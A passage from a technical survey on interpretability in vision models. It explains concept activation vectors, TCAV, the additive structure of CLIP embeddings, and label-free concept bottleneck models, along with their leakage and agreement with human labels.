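The vector for "red" ranks the lawn above the red car. More photographs of berries would not help, since they would show leaves too. A classifier could make the same mistake, because greenness does separate its two training sets. In the last column, the designer replaces the street scenes with photographs of leaves without berries, which average (0.2, 0.6). The green components cancel, so the direction becomes (0.6, 0) and the lawn's score drops to zero.

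Kim and colleagues found a similar association in a real network. They learned a vector for "CEO" from ImageNet photographs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three highest-ranked pictures all showed pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the CEO photographs. Kim and colleagues suggest sorting images this way to reveal biases in the examples used to learn a vector.

A confound can also come from the network's own training data. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained networks on synthetic images of coloured and textured shapes. When all red shapes were triangles and all triangles were red, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" were almost as similar as repeated estimates of the same vector. When colours and shapes combined freely, the two vectors were not positively associated. Vectors for mutually exclusive colours often pointed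 partly away from each other, so the vector for "red" also encoded "not blue" and "not green". A blue object in a photograph could therefore lower the score for a red object next to it.

### Controls for a learned direction

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a concept from a frozen network. High accuracy on its training photographs is weak evidence that it has learned the concept, because in a 512-dimensional embedding space a flat boundary can almost always separate 30 positive photographs from 30 negative ones, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore need to test the probe on photographs it has not seen. They can compare it with a second probe trained to separate two random sets of photographs. The second probe should score about 50% on new photographs, and the concept probe should do clearly better.

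The choice of negatives determines what the probe learns to distinguish. Nicolson and colleagues trained probes for medical concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks in skin lesions, using 70 images per concept. Accuracy was 50–65% with random images as negatives and 60–75% with images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. Probes for rulers and dark corners, which have no medical meaning but could mislead the network, reached 80–90%. Probes can thus detect easily visible by-products of photography more accurately than the concepts of interest.

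If the negative examples are very specific, the learned direction can end up distinguishing the concept only from those negatives. Kim and colleagues also trained "relative" vectors, for example with striped textures as positives and dotted and meshed textures as negatives. Such a vector measures whether a texture is more like stripes than like dots or mesh. It wasn't trained on plain surfaces, so it might give a plain belly a high score.

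The test photographs should also include new contexts. If the designer randomly splits the berry photographs into training and test halves, both will contain leaves, and the confounded vector will pass the test. Testing on photographs of red cars and green lawns would reveal the confound. The concept's position in the frame should also vary. When Nicolson and colleagues used examples with stripes on only one side of the image, the resulting vector depended mainly on that side.

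### From recovering a concept to testing its use

If a probe passes all these controls, the concept can be recovered from the embedding, but the network does not necessarily use it. The probe's weights are not part of the network, so the network's own output layer may not depend on the direction that the probe uses.

Kim and colleagues designed TCAV, short for Testing with CAVs, to connect the vector to the network's output. Let $h_k(x)$ be the network's score for class $k$, calculated from the vector $x$ at the chosen layer. The gradient $\nabla h_k(x)$ describes how the class score responds to small changes in each entry of $x$. Its dot product with the concept vector gives the response to a small step in the concept's direction:

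$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k(x)\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of images of class $k$ for which $S_k(x)$ is positive, regardless of its size. If a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

Even a vector learned from randomly chosen "positives" has a TCAV score, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training with different random negatives, typically 500 times. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this test ruled out "dotted", which had misleadingly appeared important for recognising zebras.

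To check TCAV against something close to a known answer, Kim et al. trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with words printed on them, varying the share of wrong words between networks. They then removed the words and measured accuracy, which stays high only if a network relies on the rest of the picture. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores closely followed this accuracy.

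A concept can be recovered accurately from a layer even when TCAV indicates no effect on the class scores there. Nicolson and colleagues recovered "striped" with more than 96% accuracy from every layer they tested in an ImageNet classifier, but TCAV indicated that stripes raised the scores for tigers and leopards only in a late layer, not in earlier ones. They recommend testing several layers, since vectors from different layers may capture different aspects of a concept.

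TCAV scores can also be misleading when the concept vector is flawed. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' synthetic datasets, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be other colours. A network trained to find striped triangles received a high TCAV score for "red". Yet it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so it probably did not rely on redness. The vector for "red" overlapped with the one for "triangle", so the score for "red" reflected the effect of the shape rather than the colour.

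The brightness example shows how even a perfect separator can mislead TCAV. Suppose a network's class score is the second number in the embedding, so its gradient is (0, 1). The classifier's direction (1, −1) gives a response of −1, which suggests that stripes lower the class score. The difference of means (1, 0) correctly gives 0. Pahde and colleagues confirmed the problem on artificial birds whose class depended on a single part, which an accurate network therefore had to use. TCAV scores showed the strongest possible dependence on that part in all three networks tested when they were based on differences of means, but in only one when they were based on classifier weights.

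The gradient test is much less informative when applied to CLIP's final embedding. The score for a class is $t\,x\cdot y_k$, where $y_k$ is the text embedding of the class name and $t$ is CLIP's multiplier. The gradient is $t\,y_k$ for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1 if the concept vector points towards the class's text embedding and 0 if it points away. The analyst has to use an earlier layer to get a result that varies from image to image.

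### Vectors from text and vectors from images

In CLIP, a designer can build a vector for "striped belly" from the phrase or from photographs. The raw cosine between the two vectors is a poor measure of whether they agree, because the text vector still contains the average text embedding $m_T$, while the average image embedding cancels out of a difference of means. Subtracting $m_T$ from the text vector first makes the comparison fairer. Canizales and colleagues centre their text vectors this way, estimating $m_T$ from the 13,000 most frequent words in COCO captions.

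Text-derived and image-derived vectors for the same concept may differ even after centring. A text embedding serves as the weights of a linear classifier, so in the brightness example a good text vector may be closer to the classifier's direction (1, −1) than to the difference of means (1, 0). Both directions represent stripes, but their cosine is only 0.71. A moderate cosine between a text-derived and an image-derived vector therefore would not prove that either is wrong.

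Researchers have also looked for agreement between text and image representations in models that process both in the same layers, unlike CLIP, which has a separate encoder for each. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) describes a method that takes a layer's vector for a word such as "Jupiter" and generates an image whose representation at that layer points in the same direction. A separate model then tries to identify what the image depicts. If it identifies Jupiter, the text and image representations must correspond at that layer. If it doesn't, the search for a suitable image may have failed, so the results give only a lower bound on the agreement.

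For detecting concepts, accuracy on labelled photographs matters more than the angle between the vectors. In the original CLIP experiments, Radford and colleagues found that classifiers built from class names performed about as well, on average, as linear classifiers trained on four labelled images per class. Those tests used whole classes, which captions often name. Captions less often mention details such as the pattern on a bird's belly, so a few labelled photographs might help more with those. But small attributes can also be hard to learn from images, as the medical probes with 70 examples per concept show.

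A more recent comparison comes from Llama-3.2-Vision, a model that answers questions about images. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, compared vectors learned from labelled examples with simply asking the model whether a concept was present. They report F1 averaged over concepts, giving common concepts more weight:

| Method | COCO | OpenSurfaces | Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
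| Learned vector, applied to the token that summarises the image | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Learned vector, scores averaged over all tokens | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Question in words | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.68 |

On all three datasets, asking Llama about the concept in words worked better than applying the learned vector to the summary token. Averaging the vector's scores over all tokens removed most or all of the difference, and using single patches worked better still. The choice of where to apply a learned vector can therefore matter as much as having labels. Asking Llama a question is different from using a text embedding, so the ranking may not carry over to CLIP.

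Text vectors require no labels, but they depend on the wording of the prompt. Uselis and colleagues used learned probes for their main experiments to avoid problems with prompts, then repeated the analysis with text vectors on two datasets and reached the same conclusions about how concepts combine.

### When one direction works in every context

A single vector for "red" works equally well on bikes and houses only if redness changes both embeddings in the same way. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, express this condition for CLIP's text embeddings as a sum:

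$$y_{\text{red bike}} = u_0 + u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{bike}}$$

Here $u_0$ is the average embedding of all the colour–object combinations, and Trager and colleagues call the other terms "ideal words". If every combination follows this pattern, the difference between "red bike" and "blue bike" equals the difference between "red house" and "blue house". The estimated ideal word for green is the average of the embeddings of "a green bike" and "a green house", minus $u_0$. It differs from the embedding of the word "green" alone and depends on the chosen objects. "Green house" is an awkward choice because it can also suggest a greenhouse. Trager and colleagues found that adding ideal words to $u_0$ often approximates CLIP's text embeddings well.

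They also prove that the embeddings are exact sums of a colour vector and an object vector if and only if colour and object are independent given the image. In CLIP's probability model, the log probability of an image and a text occurring together is the dot product of their embeddings plus a constant, so adding vectors multiplies probabilities. A photograph of a red bike in front of a blue house breaks this independence, because the object determines the colour. If the sums are exact, the scores for "red bike" and "blue house" must have the same total as those for "blue bike" and "red house", even though only the first pair is correct.

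Uselis and colleagues ask what image embeddings must look like for a probe trained on some combinations of concepts to work on all the others. They require that the probe can represent every combination, that it classifies unseen combinations correctly, and that its probabilities stay the same whichever permitted set of combinations it was trained on. They prove that, under these requirements, the embedding must be a sum of one vector per concept, and the changes produced by different concepts must be orthogonal (at right angles).

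To see why right angles matter, suppose red adds (1, 0) to an embedding and green adds (0.5, 1). The embeddings are already additive, but the two changes are not at right angles.

| Photograph | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Neither colour | (0, 0) |
| Red only | (1, 0) |
| Green only | (0.5, 1) |
| Both colours | (1.5, 1) |

A linear probe trained for long enough with the usual loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin between positives and negatives. If the "both colours" photograph is missing from training, the probe for "red" points along (2, −1) and classifies that photograph correctly. If the "green only" photograph is missing instead, the probe points along (1, 0) with its boundary at 0.5, and the missing photograph lies exactly on that boundary. The vector for "red" therefore depends on which combinations the designer collected. If green added (0, 1) instead, both training sets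 would give the direction (1, 0), and both probes would classify their missing photographs correctly.

The proof covers concepts with two values, a frozen encoder, and linear probes trained by gradient descent. It requires the probes to give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set is used, even one with just a starting combination and, for each concept, one further example with that concept changed. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that this is an idealisation. Real encoders could generalise fairly well while meeting the conditions only approximately. The theory describes an image as a list of concept values, which leaves out which attribute belongs to which object.

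Linear probes can classify every combination of $k$ concepts correctly only if the embedding has at least $k$ dimensions. A 512-dimensional embedding meets this requirement for CUB's 312 attributes, but not for 1,000 concepts that can all vary freely.

Uselis and colleagues then tested CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, mostly on synthetic images that combine properties such as shape, colour and position. They estimated each concept's vector by averaging, then measured how well sums of these vectors explained the variation in the embeddings. On a scale where 1 means the sums explain all of the variation, the models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The calculation covered only the part of the embedding that the probes use, and even there the sums missed about half of the variation.

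The models came closer to meeting the right-angle condition. Directions belonging to different concepts had an average cosine of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. After training on 10% of the combinations, models whose embeddings followed the sum more closely also classified more unseen combinations correctly. This correlation does not prove that the additive structure caused the better results, but it gives designers a reason to test a vector for "striped belly" on species, poses and backgrounds missing from its training photographs.

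## How concept bottleneck models use CLIP scores

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts the class from concept scores alone, so users can see which concepts led to a prediction and correct a score that looks wrong. Whether the explanation or correction makes sense depends on what the scores measure.

### Bottlenecks trained on human labels

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a classifier into two parts. A network $g$ predicts the concepts from the image, and a second model $f$ predicts the class from the concepts, so the full prediction is $f(g(x))$. They compared three ways of training the parts:

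- An independent bottleneck trains $f$ on the annotators' concept labels.
- A sequential bottleneck trains $g$ first, then trains $f$ on the outputs of $g$.
- A joint bottleneck trains both parts together, minimising the class loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss. With a small $\lambda$, training can give up concept accuracy to gain class accuracy.

On CUB, the joint bottleneck misidentified the species in 19.9% of test photographs and the independent one in 24.0%, compared with 17.5% for a similar network trained without concepts. The concept predictions were wrong only about 3% of the time. However, Koh and colleagues had given every photograph of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote. If most crows had black wings, every crow was labelled as having them. A network could therefore get many of these labels right by recognising the species, even when the relevant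 part of the bird was hidden.

Concept bottleneck models graded arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts. Replacing two predicted concepts with the radiologists' values at test time cut the root mean square error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

The drawback is that the training images need concept labels. Labelling every CUB photograph for every attribute takes about 3.7 million judgements, and most image collections have no concept labels. CLIP scores can replace these labels, since CLIP can score any phrase against any image.

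### One photograph through the pipeline

Without annotators, a designer first needs a list of concepts. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, got theirs from GPT-3, a language model. For each class, they asked for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then filtered the answers, deleting any phrase that

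- had more than 30 characters;
- had a cosine similarity above 0.85 with a class name, since a bottleneck containing "sparrow" would explain nothing;
- had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a phrase already on the list;
- scored too low in CLIP even on its five best-matching training images.

A fifth filter comes after training. Newer designs still follow this procedure. For example, *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) uses two of the three prompts, now with GPT-4, and similar filters.

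Filtering out low-scoring concepts is meant to remove those that never appear in the images, but it relies on CLIP to identify them. Typical scores also differ between phrases, so a single cut-off can remove a visible concept and keep an absent one.

Next, the program scores the photograph for every remaining phrase, and a linear layer multiplies each score by a learned weight for each class. Oikarinen and colleagues keep explanations short by penalising the absolute size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. They adjusted the penalty to leave 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

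In an invented example with two species and two concepts, a photograph shows a chipping sparrow. The bird has a plain belly, but the photograph's standardised score for "striped belly" is 1.5.

| Concept | Score | Weight for song sparrow | Contribution | Weight for chipping sparrow | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped belly | 1.5 | 2 | 3.0 | −1 | −1.5 |
| reddish-brown cap | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
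| **Total** | | | **2.5** | | **−0.5** |

The model predicts a song sparrow, mainly because of the contribution from "striped belly". A user sees that the belly is plain and changes the score from 1.5 to −1.5. The totals become −3.5 for song sparrow and 2.5 for chipping sparrow, so the prediction changes to chipping sparrow.

The value −1.5 is the designer's choice, because no particular text score means "absent". Koh and colleagues had a similar problem with the raw outputs of their bird models. They corrected a concept only if the relevant body part was visible, setting it to the 95th percentile of its training outputs if the concept was present and to the 5th percentile if it was absent.

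### Feeding scores straight to the classifier

The simplest designs use dot products with concept vectors as the bottleneck. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a frozen network and compute

$$s_i = \frac{x\cdot c_i}{\|c_i\|^2}$$

for each concept vector $c_i$. The vector can be a concept activation vector, learned from 50 pairs of images with and without the concept, or the CLIP embedding of a phrase. The phrases come from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers".

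Classifiers that used text vectors were more accurate than those that used vectors learned from examples. They scored 83.3% against 77.7% on CIFAR-10, and 60.0% against 52.0% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. But the text versions also had more concepts (206 and 527, compared with 170), which may account for some or all of the gain.

A classifier using CLIP's full embedding reached 70.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100. To bring their concept-based classifier closer to that, Yuksekgonul and colleagues added a second classifier that takes the embedding as input and corrects the concept-based prediction. The combined model reached 69.1%, but the concepts don't explain the second classifier's corrections.

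Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, closed most of the gap with many more concepts. Their model, LaBo, asks GPT-3 for 500 sentences about each class, splits them into short phrases and deletes the class names. It then selects up to 50 phrases per class, which makes 10,000 for CUB's 200 species. One part of the selection rule rewards variety. The other rewards phrases whose scores are concentrated in a few classes:

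$$D(c)=\sum_{y} p(y\mid c)\,\log p(y\mid c), \qquad p(y\mid c)=\frac{\bar s(y,c)}{\sum_{y'}\bar s(y',c)}$$

Here $\bar s(y,c)$ is the average score of phrase $c$ on training images of class $y$. If a phrase scores equally on two classes, $D$ is −log 2, or about −0.69; it would reach its maximum of 0 if the phrase scored on only one. The rule favours phrases whose CLIP scores differ between classes, whether or not those scores reflect the property the phrase names.

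LaBo's average accuracy over eleven datasets was 85.7% when trained on all the data, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier on the full embedding. With one labelled image per class, LaBo reached 63.4% and the linear classifier 51.7%. The associations GPT-3 provides between phrases and classes help most when there are few training images.

With all the training data, choosing phrases at random from GPT-3's candidates still gave 85.1% accuracy, so the exact choice of concepts evidently mattered little. High accuracy also did not require CLIP to recognise the concepts as people do, since annotators accepted only 14% of the images that CLIP ranked highest for LaBo's most heavily weighted phrases.

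### Training a network to imitate CLIP

Oikarinen and colleagues' Label-free CBM can explain networks other than CLIP. It takes the embedding $f(x)$ from any image network and learns a matrix $W_c$ that turns it into concept scores. CLIP supplies the targets. For concept $i$, let $P_i$ be the list of CLIP's text scores on all the training images, and $q_i$ the list of the new network's scores on the same images. Training minimises

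$$L(W_c)=-\sum_{i}\cos\big(z(q_i)^3,\; z(P_i)^3\big)$$

Here $z$ standardises a list of scores, and the cube applies to each entry separately. The loss is called "cos cubed" because it takes the cosine of the cubed scores. A standardised score of 2 is four times as large as one of 0.5, but 64 times as large after cubing, so the network has to match CLIP mainly on the images that CLIP scores unusually high or low.

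After training, the fifth filter removes every concept whose similarity to CLIP's scores on validation images is below 0.45, a cut-off that Oikarinen and colleagues chose by hand. The filter tests agreement with CLIP, so a concept that CLIP consistently scores incorrectly can pass.

Label-free CBM reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the original network, and 74.3% on CUB, compared with 76.7%. The CUB network had already learned to recognise the 200 bird species, so it could have reproduced CLIP's "striped belly" scores partly by recognising species that tend to score high.

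*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaced CLIP's similarities with labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a phrase and draws boxes around matching regions of an image. As Debole and colleagues describe the method, it discards low-quality detections and trains the concept scores on the remaining yes-or-no labels. It can also add the boxed regions to the training set as separate images, which discourages the network from relying on the background. A person can check the boxes because they mark where the concept is supposed to be, but the network learns any errors the detector makes.

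*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) compared several designs using the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The table gives accuracies in percent. All are from that paper except LaBo's, which Yang and colleagues measured with the same version of CLIP.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the full embedding | 88.8 | 70.1 | 72.1 |
| Original CBM, human labels | – | – | 65.1 |
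| Post-hoc CBM | 84.5 | 56.0 | 63.6 |
| LaBo | 87.9 | 69.1 | – |
| Label-free CBM | 86.4 | 65.1 | 62.4 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6 | 66.5 | 66.0 |

Label-free CBM is 12 points less accurate on CUB here than with the network trained on bird species, so the choice of image network matters more than most differences between designs.

### Leakage

A concept bottleneck model can classify accurately even when its named concepts don't fully explain its predictions. This can happen through leakage, where the concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the named concepts mean.

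Suppose a dataset has two equally common species, and a wing is visible in every photograph. The CLIP score for "wing" is always 0.251 for one species and 0.249 for the other. A linear layer can subtract 0.25 and multiply by 1,000, which gives +1 for one species and −1 for the other. The model is then always right, and its explanation for every prediction is "wing", even though the presence of a wing cannot distinguish the species.

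Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure this with

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\max\{0,\; I(s;y)-I(a;y)\}}{H(y)}$$

where $s$ is the predicted score for a concept, $a$ the true value and $y$ the class. The mutual information $I$ is the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and $H(y)$ is the amount needed to identify the class. In the example, identifying one of two equally common species takes one bit. The true value of "wing" reveals 0 bits and the score reveals 1, so the leakage is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum.

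Debole and colleagues test for leakage by comparing two classifiers. They order the concepts by how strongly each one's true labels correlate with the class, from weakest to strongest. They then train one classifier on the true labels of the first few concepts and another on the predicted scores for the same concepts. If the predicted scores give a higher F1, they contain class information that the true labels lack. The measure averages this gain in F1 over every number of concepts and rescales it to a maximum of 1.

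Neither measure proves that the extra information is illegitimate. A yes-or-no label for "striped belly" doesn't record how bold the stripes are. If one species has bolder stripes, a score that reflects this would count as leaking, even though it describes the belly correctly.

Leakage also undermines human correction. If a user confirms that the wing is present and the program sets its score to a standard value of 0.25, the score no longer differs between the species and the model can no longer use it to distinguish them. Koh and colleagues saw a similar effect in a joint x-ray model trained with very little weight on the concept loss, where replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error.

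Rounding scores to "present" or "absent" would stop the leak in this example unless the threshold is between 0.249 and 0.251, which is where a threshold chosen to maximise class accuracy would be.

### When random words work as well

If leakage is common, concept names may hardly affect accuracy. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan et al., 2023) tested this on CUB by replacing GPT-3's descriptions with random combinations of one to five English words. With 512 phrases, the random words classified birds as accurately as the descriptions, but their accuracy fell sharply with 64.

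Linear algebra suggests why. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, $(x_1, x_2)$, and the second one records the striped belly. Two meaningless phrases have the text embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so their scores are

$$s_1=x_1, \qquad s_2=0.6\,x_1+0.8\,x_2$$

Neither phrase mentions bellies, but $1.25\,s_2-0.75\,s_1$ equals $x_2$ exactly. A linear layer can learn these two weights from the class labels and then use the striped belly as if it were one of the listed concepts.

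The same holds in higher dimensions. If the rows of a matrix $E$ are the text embeddings of the phrases, the bottleneck computes $Ex$ and the linear layer computes $WEx$. If $E$ has as many linearly independent rows as the image embedding has dimensions, a suitable $W$ can reproduce any linear classifier on that embedding. Several CLIP models use 512-dimensional embeddings, so 512 random phrases can preserve all the information in them. With 64 phrases, the bottleneck keeps only 64 linear combinations of the 512 numbers, so the choice of phrases matters.

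Random words also work without training, when a program adds descriptions to the class name, as in "strawberry, which has seeds", and averages the scores of the resulting prompts. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth et al., 2023) found that random descriptors worked as well as those written by a language model. This method has no linear layer to recombine the scores, so the explanation is instead that every prompt still contains the class name.

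Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, measured how much the class name contributes on ImageNet:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class name only | 55.3% |
| Class name with language-model descriptions | 59.5% |
| Descriptions only | 15.5% |

The descriptions alone do far better than chance, which is 0.1% for 1,000 classes, but most of the accuracy comes from the class name. Some descriptions also don't match the images. A language model describes strawberries as red, but the strawberries in ImageNet-Sketch are all colourless line drawings.

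Gare and colleagues then selected, from the same pool of phrases, the five that best characterised each class according to CLIP's scores on training images. Accuracy without class names rose from 15.5% to 19.4%, and a larger pool raised it to 23.8%. Meaningful phrases can therefore provide some evidence of an image's class on their own, but a test has to exclude the class name to show this.

### Limiting the number of concepts

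One response to the random-word results is to restrict how many concepts each class can use. VLG-CBM comes with a measure for this, the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

$$\mathrm{NEC}(W)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{y=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\{W_{yj}\neq 0\}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $M$ is the number of concepts. Comparing models at the same value, such as five, prevents a design from gaining accuracy just by combining more scores. Reconstructing "striped belly" from random phrases generally takes many weights, so random phrases should do worse when the number of weights is strictly limited. A short list is also easier for a person to read.

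Limiting the number of phrases lowers accuracy even when the phrases are meaningful. When Gare and colleagues removed their limit of five phrases per class and weighted all the phrases in the larger pool, accuracy without class names rose from 23.8% to 45.5%. Choosing the phrases carefully can reduce this drop. Yan and colleagues report that 16 attributes selected by their method performed about as well on CUB as the 312 defined by people.

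A limit on weights doesn't prevent leakage within a single score. The model in the wing example has an NEC of 1 and perfect accuracy, but its explanation is wrong.

### Designs from 2026

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, wanted explanations that also work for classes absent from training. Their method, EZPC, multiplies both the image embedding $v$ and the text embedding $t_k$ of each class name by a learned matrix $A$ with one column per concept. This gives a list of concept values for the image, $c_x=vA$, and one for the class, $c_k=t_kA$. The class score is their dot product:

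$$c_x\cdot c_k=\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_x^{(j)}\,c_k^{(j)}$$

Each term is one concept's contribution. If "feathers" has the value 0.3 for the image and 0.4 for the class, it contributes 0.12.

$A$ starts out as $\Phi$, the matrix of CLIP's text embeddings for the concept phrases. Training then minimises

$$L=\frac{1}{dm}\sum_{i,j}(A_{ij}-\Phi_{ij})^2+\lambda\,L_{\text{recon}}$$

The squared differences form the matching loss, which keeps each column close to its phrase. The reconstruction loss $L_{\text{recon}}$ measures how much the class probabilities differ from CLIP's.

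Ozdemir and colleagues trained on 80% of the classes in each dataset and tested on all of them. They compared EZPC with CLIP and with Z-CBM and SpLiCE, which both rebuild each image's embedding from concept vectors. The table shows the harmonic mean of the accuracies on seen and unseen classes, in percent.

| | CLIP | EZPC | Z-CBM | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 40.8 | 40.3 | 36.5 | 27.0 |
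| ImageNet-100 | 69.3 | 68.2 | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| CUB | 47.4 | 46.5 | 18.9 | 7.0 |
| ImageNet-1K | 53.0 | 48.1 | 46.2 | 30.0 |
| Places365 | 36.2 | 35.2 | 35.7 | 28.2 |

The concept contributions add up to the class score, which is why Ozdemir and colleagues call the explanations faithful by construction, but this does not establish that the concepts are in the image. The class score equals $vAA^{\top}t_k^{\top}$. Replacing $A$ with $AR$, where $R$ is any rotation of the concept space, leaves $AA^{\top}$ and therefore every prediction unchanged, but it can completely change the values of the individual concepts. Accuracy and reconstruction loss also stay the same, so only the matching loss ties each column of $A$ to its phrase.

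On the seen classes of ImageNet-100, raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1 increased accuracy from 37.7% to 69.9%, but raising it beyond 10 brought almost no further gain. In Ozdemir and colleagues' example images, $\lambda=1$ produced relevant concepts, while $\lambda=100$ introduced unrelated ones.

CHOQOLATE, by Kazmierczak and colleagues, starts from the observation that CLIP often cannot separate related concepts. In photographs of cats, the score for "tail" rises together with those for "hair" and "muzzle", even when only the face is visible. CHOQOLATE merges such concepts into a few nodes, each of which combines the rescaled scores $u_j$ with a Choquet integral:

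$$C(u)=\sum_j a_j u_j+\sum_{j<l}\big(b_{jl}\min(u_j,u_l)+c_{jl}\max(u_j,u_l)\big)$$

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The minimum of the two concepts' scores is high only if both are high, and the maximum is high if either is. Suppose "hair" scores 0.8 and "tail" 0.6, with weights of 0.2 on "hair" alone, 0.5 on the minimum and 0.3 on the maximum. The node's value is 0.16 + 0.30 + 0.24 = 0.70. Splitting the weights on the minimum and maximum equally between the two concepts gives "hair" 60% of the node's total weight and "tail" 40%.

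A second layer of Choquet integrals turns the nodes into class scores. The model learns which concepts to group together during training, using only class labels. Kazmierczak and colleagues gave every method eight nodes or dimensions and compared CHOQOLATE with Post-hoc CBM, two sparse concept-based methods and sparse autoencoders. CHOQOLATE ranked first in accuracy on two of four datasets and second on the other two. On CUB, where each method had only eight numbers to distinguish 200 species, it reached 34.2%, against 35.8% for the best competitor, whose results varied much more between runs.

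A single node labelled "hair, muzzle, tail" reflects what CLIP's scores can support more accurately than three separate values would, but it can't show whether the tail is visible. Such a node is mainly useful for removing concepts that mislead the classifier. For example, a user can set all the weights for "water" to zero without retraining, although correlated concepts may still carry some of the same information.

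Moreau and colleagues' f-CBM is designed to detect concepts accurately while reducing leakage. It joins the CLIP embeddings of an image and a text and predicts concept scores from the result. Its training loss penalizes class errors, concept errors and leakage. The leakage term is the squared difference between how much information the predicted concept values give about the class and how much the true values give. The final layer learns a curve for each pair of concept and class instead of a single weight, so a concept's contribution can level off at high scores. This makes the concept scores less likely to compensate for an overly simple classifier.

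The comparison on CUB used 15 of the 200 species. These are the results with the smaller of two CLIP models:

| Method | Accuracy | Concept error | Task leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CLIP, no concepts | 91.3% | – | – |
| Independent bottleneck | 66.2% | 0.121 | 0.032 |
| Label-free CBM | 69.8% | 1.404 | 0.063 |
| CT-CBM, which keeps only easily detected concepts | 70.2% | 0.221 | 0.029 |
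| f-CBM | 79.3% | 0.200 | 0.026 |

With the larger CLIP model on CUB, Moreau and colleagues measured a leakage of 0.045 for f-CBM and 0.025 for the independent bottleneck. This contradicts their claim that f-CBM has by far the lowest leakage on every dataset with both CLIP models. Label-free CBM's large concept error may be partly an artefact of its loss, which standardises the scores, so the network doesn't learn their original scale.

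The "true" concept values for CUB are also a problem, because they are similarity scores from a version of CLIP fine-tuned on the attribute labels. The text input with each photograph paraphrases the bird's labelled attributes, so f-CBM can get "striped belly" from the text without detecting it in the photograph. A low concept error in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model recognises concepts from the photograph.

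On a set of news articles with photographs, f-CBM was the only method whose accuracy kept improving as the researchers replaced more of the predicted concept values with "true" ones. CT-CBM's accuracy fell, as one would expect if its scores had carried class information that the corrections erased. The "true" values again came from models, including CLIP, so the experiment does not show how f-CBM would respond to corrections from a person looking at the photograph.

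## How well concept scores agree with human labels

To find out whether the concept "striped belly" scores high on the right photographs, researchers have to compare its scores with people's judgements. Class accuracy and agreement with CLIP's own scores do not show this. Two studies that tried this comparison came to opposite conclusions about CLIP.

### Two studies that seem to conflict

In *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?*, Yun, Bhalla and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP, ViLT and ALBEF, which are all trained on images with captions. ViLT processes the words and the picture together from the start, while ALBEF encodes them separately, then combines the outputs in later layers. They scored each image for a fixed list of simple concepts, then trained a linear classifier to predict the image's class from those scores. For the bird dataset CUB, they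 used the dataset's own 312 attributes, written as prompts such as "a photo of bird whose bill shape is needle".

They judged the result in two ways. *Usefulness* is the classifier's accuracy on new images. For *interpretability*, they took the trained classifier and replaced the model's scores with the true labels, 1 for present and 0 for absent. If the classifier has learned that a red-winged blackbird is black with red on its wings, true labels should help it. If it has learned to expect a high score for "green", because the birds were photographed against green backgrounds, true labels should hurt it. The measure is a gap in accuracy:

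$$\Delta = \mathrm{Acc}\big(H_{\text{true}}(a)\big) - \mathrm{Acc}\big(H_{\text{model}}(a)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the list of true labels, $H_{\text{true}}$ is a classifier trained on true labels, and $H_{\text{model}}$ is the one trained on the model's scores. A small gap means the two classifiers combine concepts in similar ways.

The second dataset was MIT-States, which has 53,000 photographs of objects in particular states, such as "ripe apple". Its figures combine accuracy on state-object pairs that appeared in training with accuracy on new pairs. All values are percentages.

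| | CUB, model's scores | CUB, true labels | MIT-States, model's scores | MIT-States, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 52.6 | 8.0 | 20.4 | 47.7 |
| ViLT | 40.1 | 9.2 | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| ALBEF | 44.6 | 7.6 | 18.5 | 53.0 |
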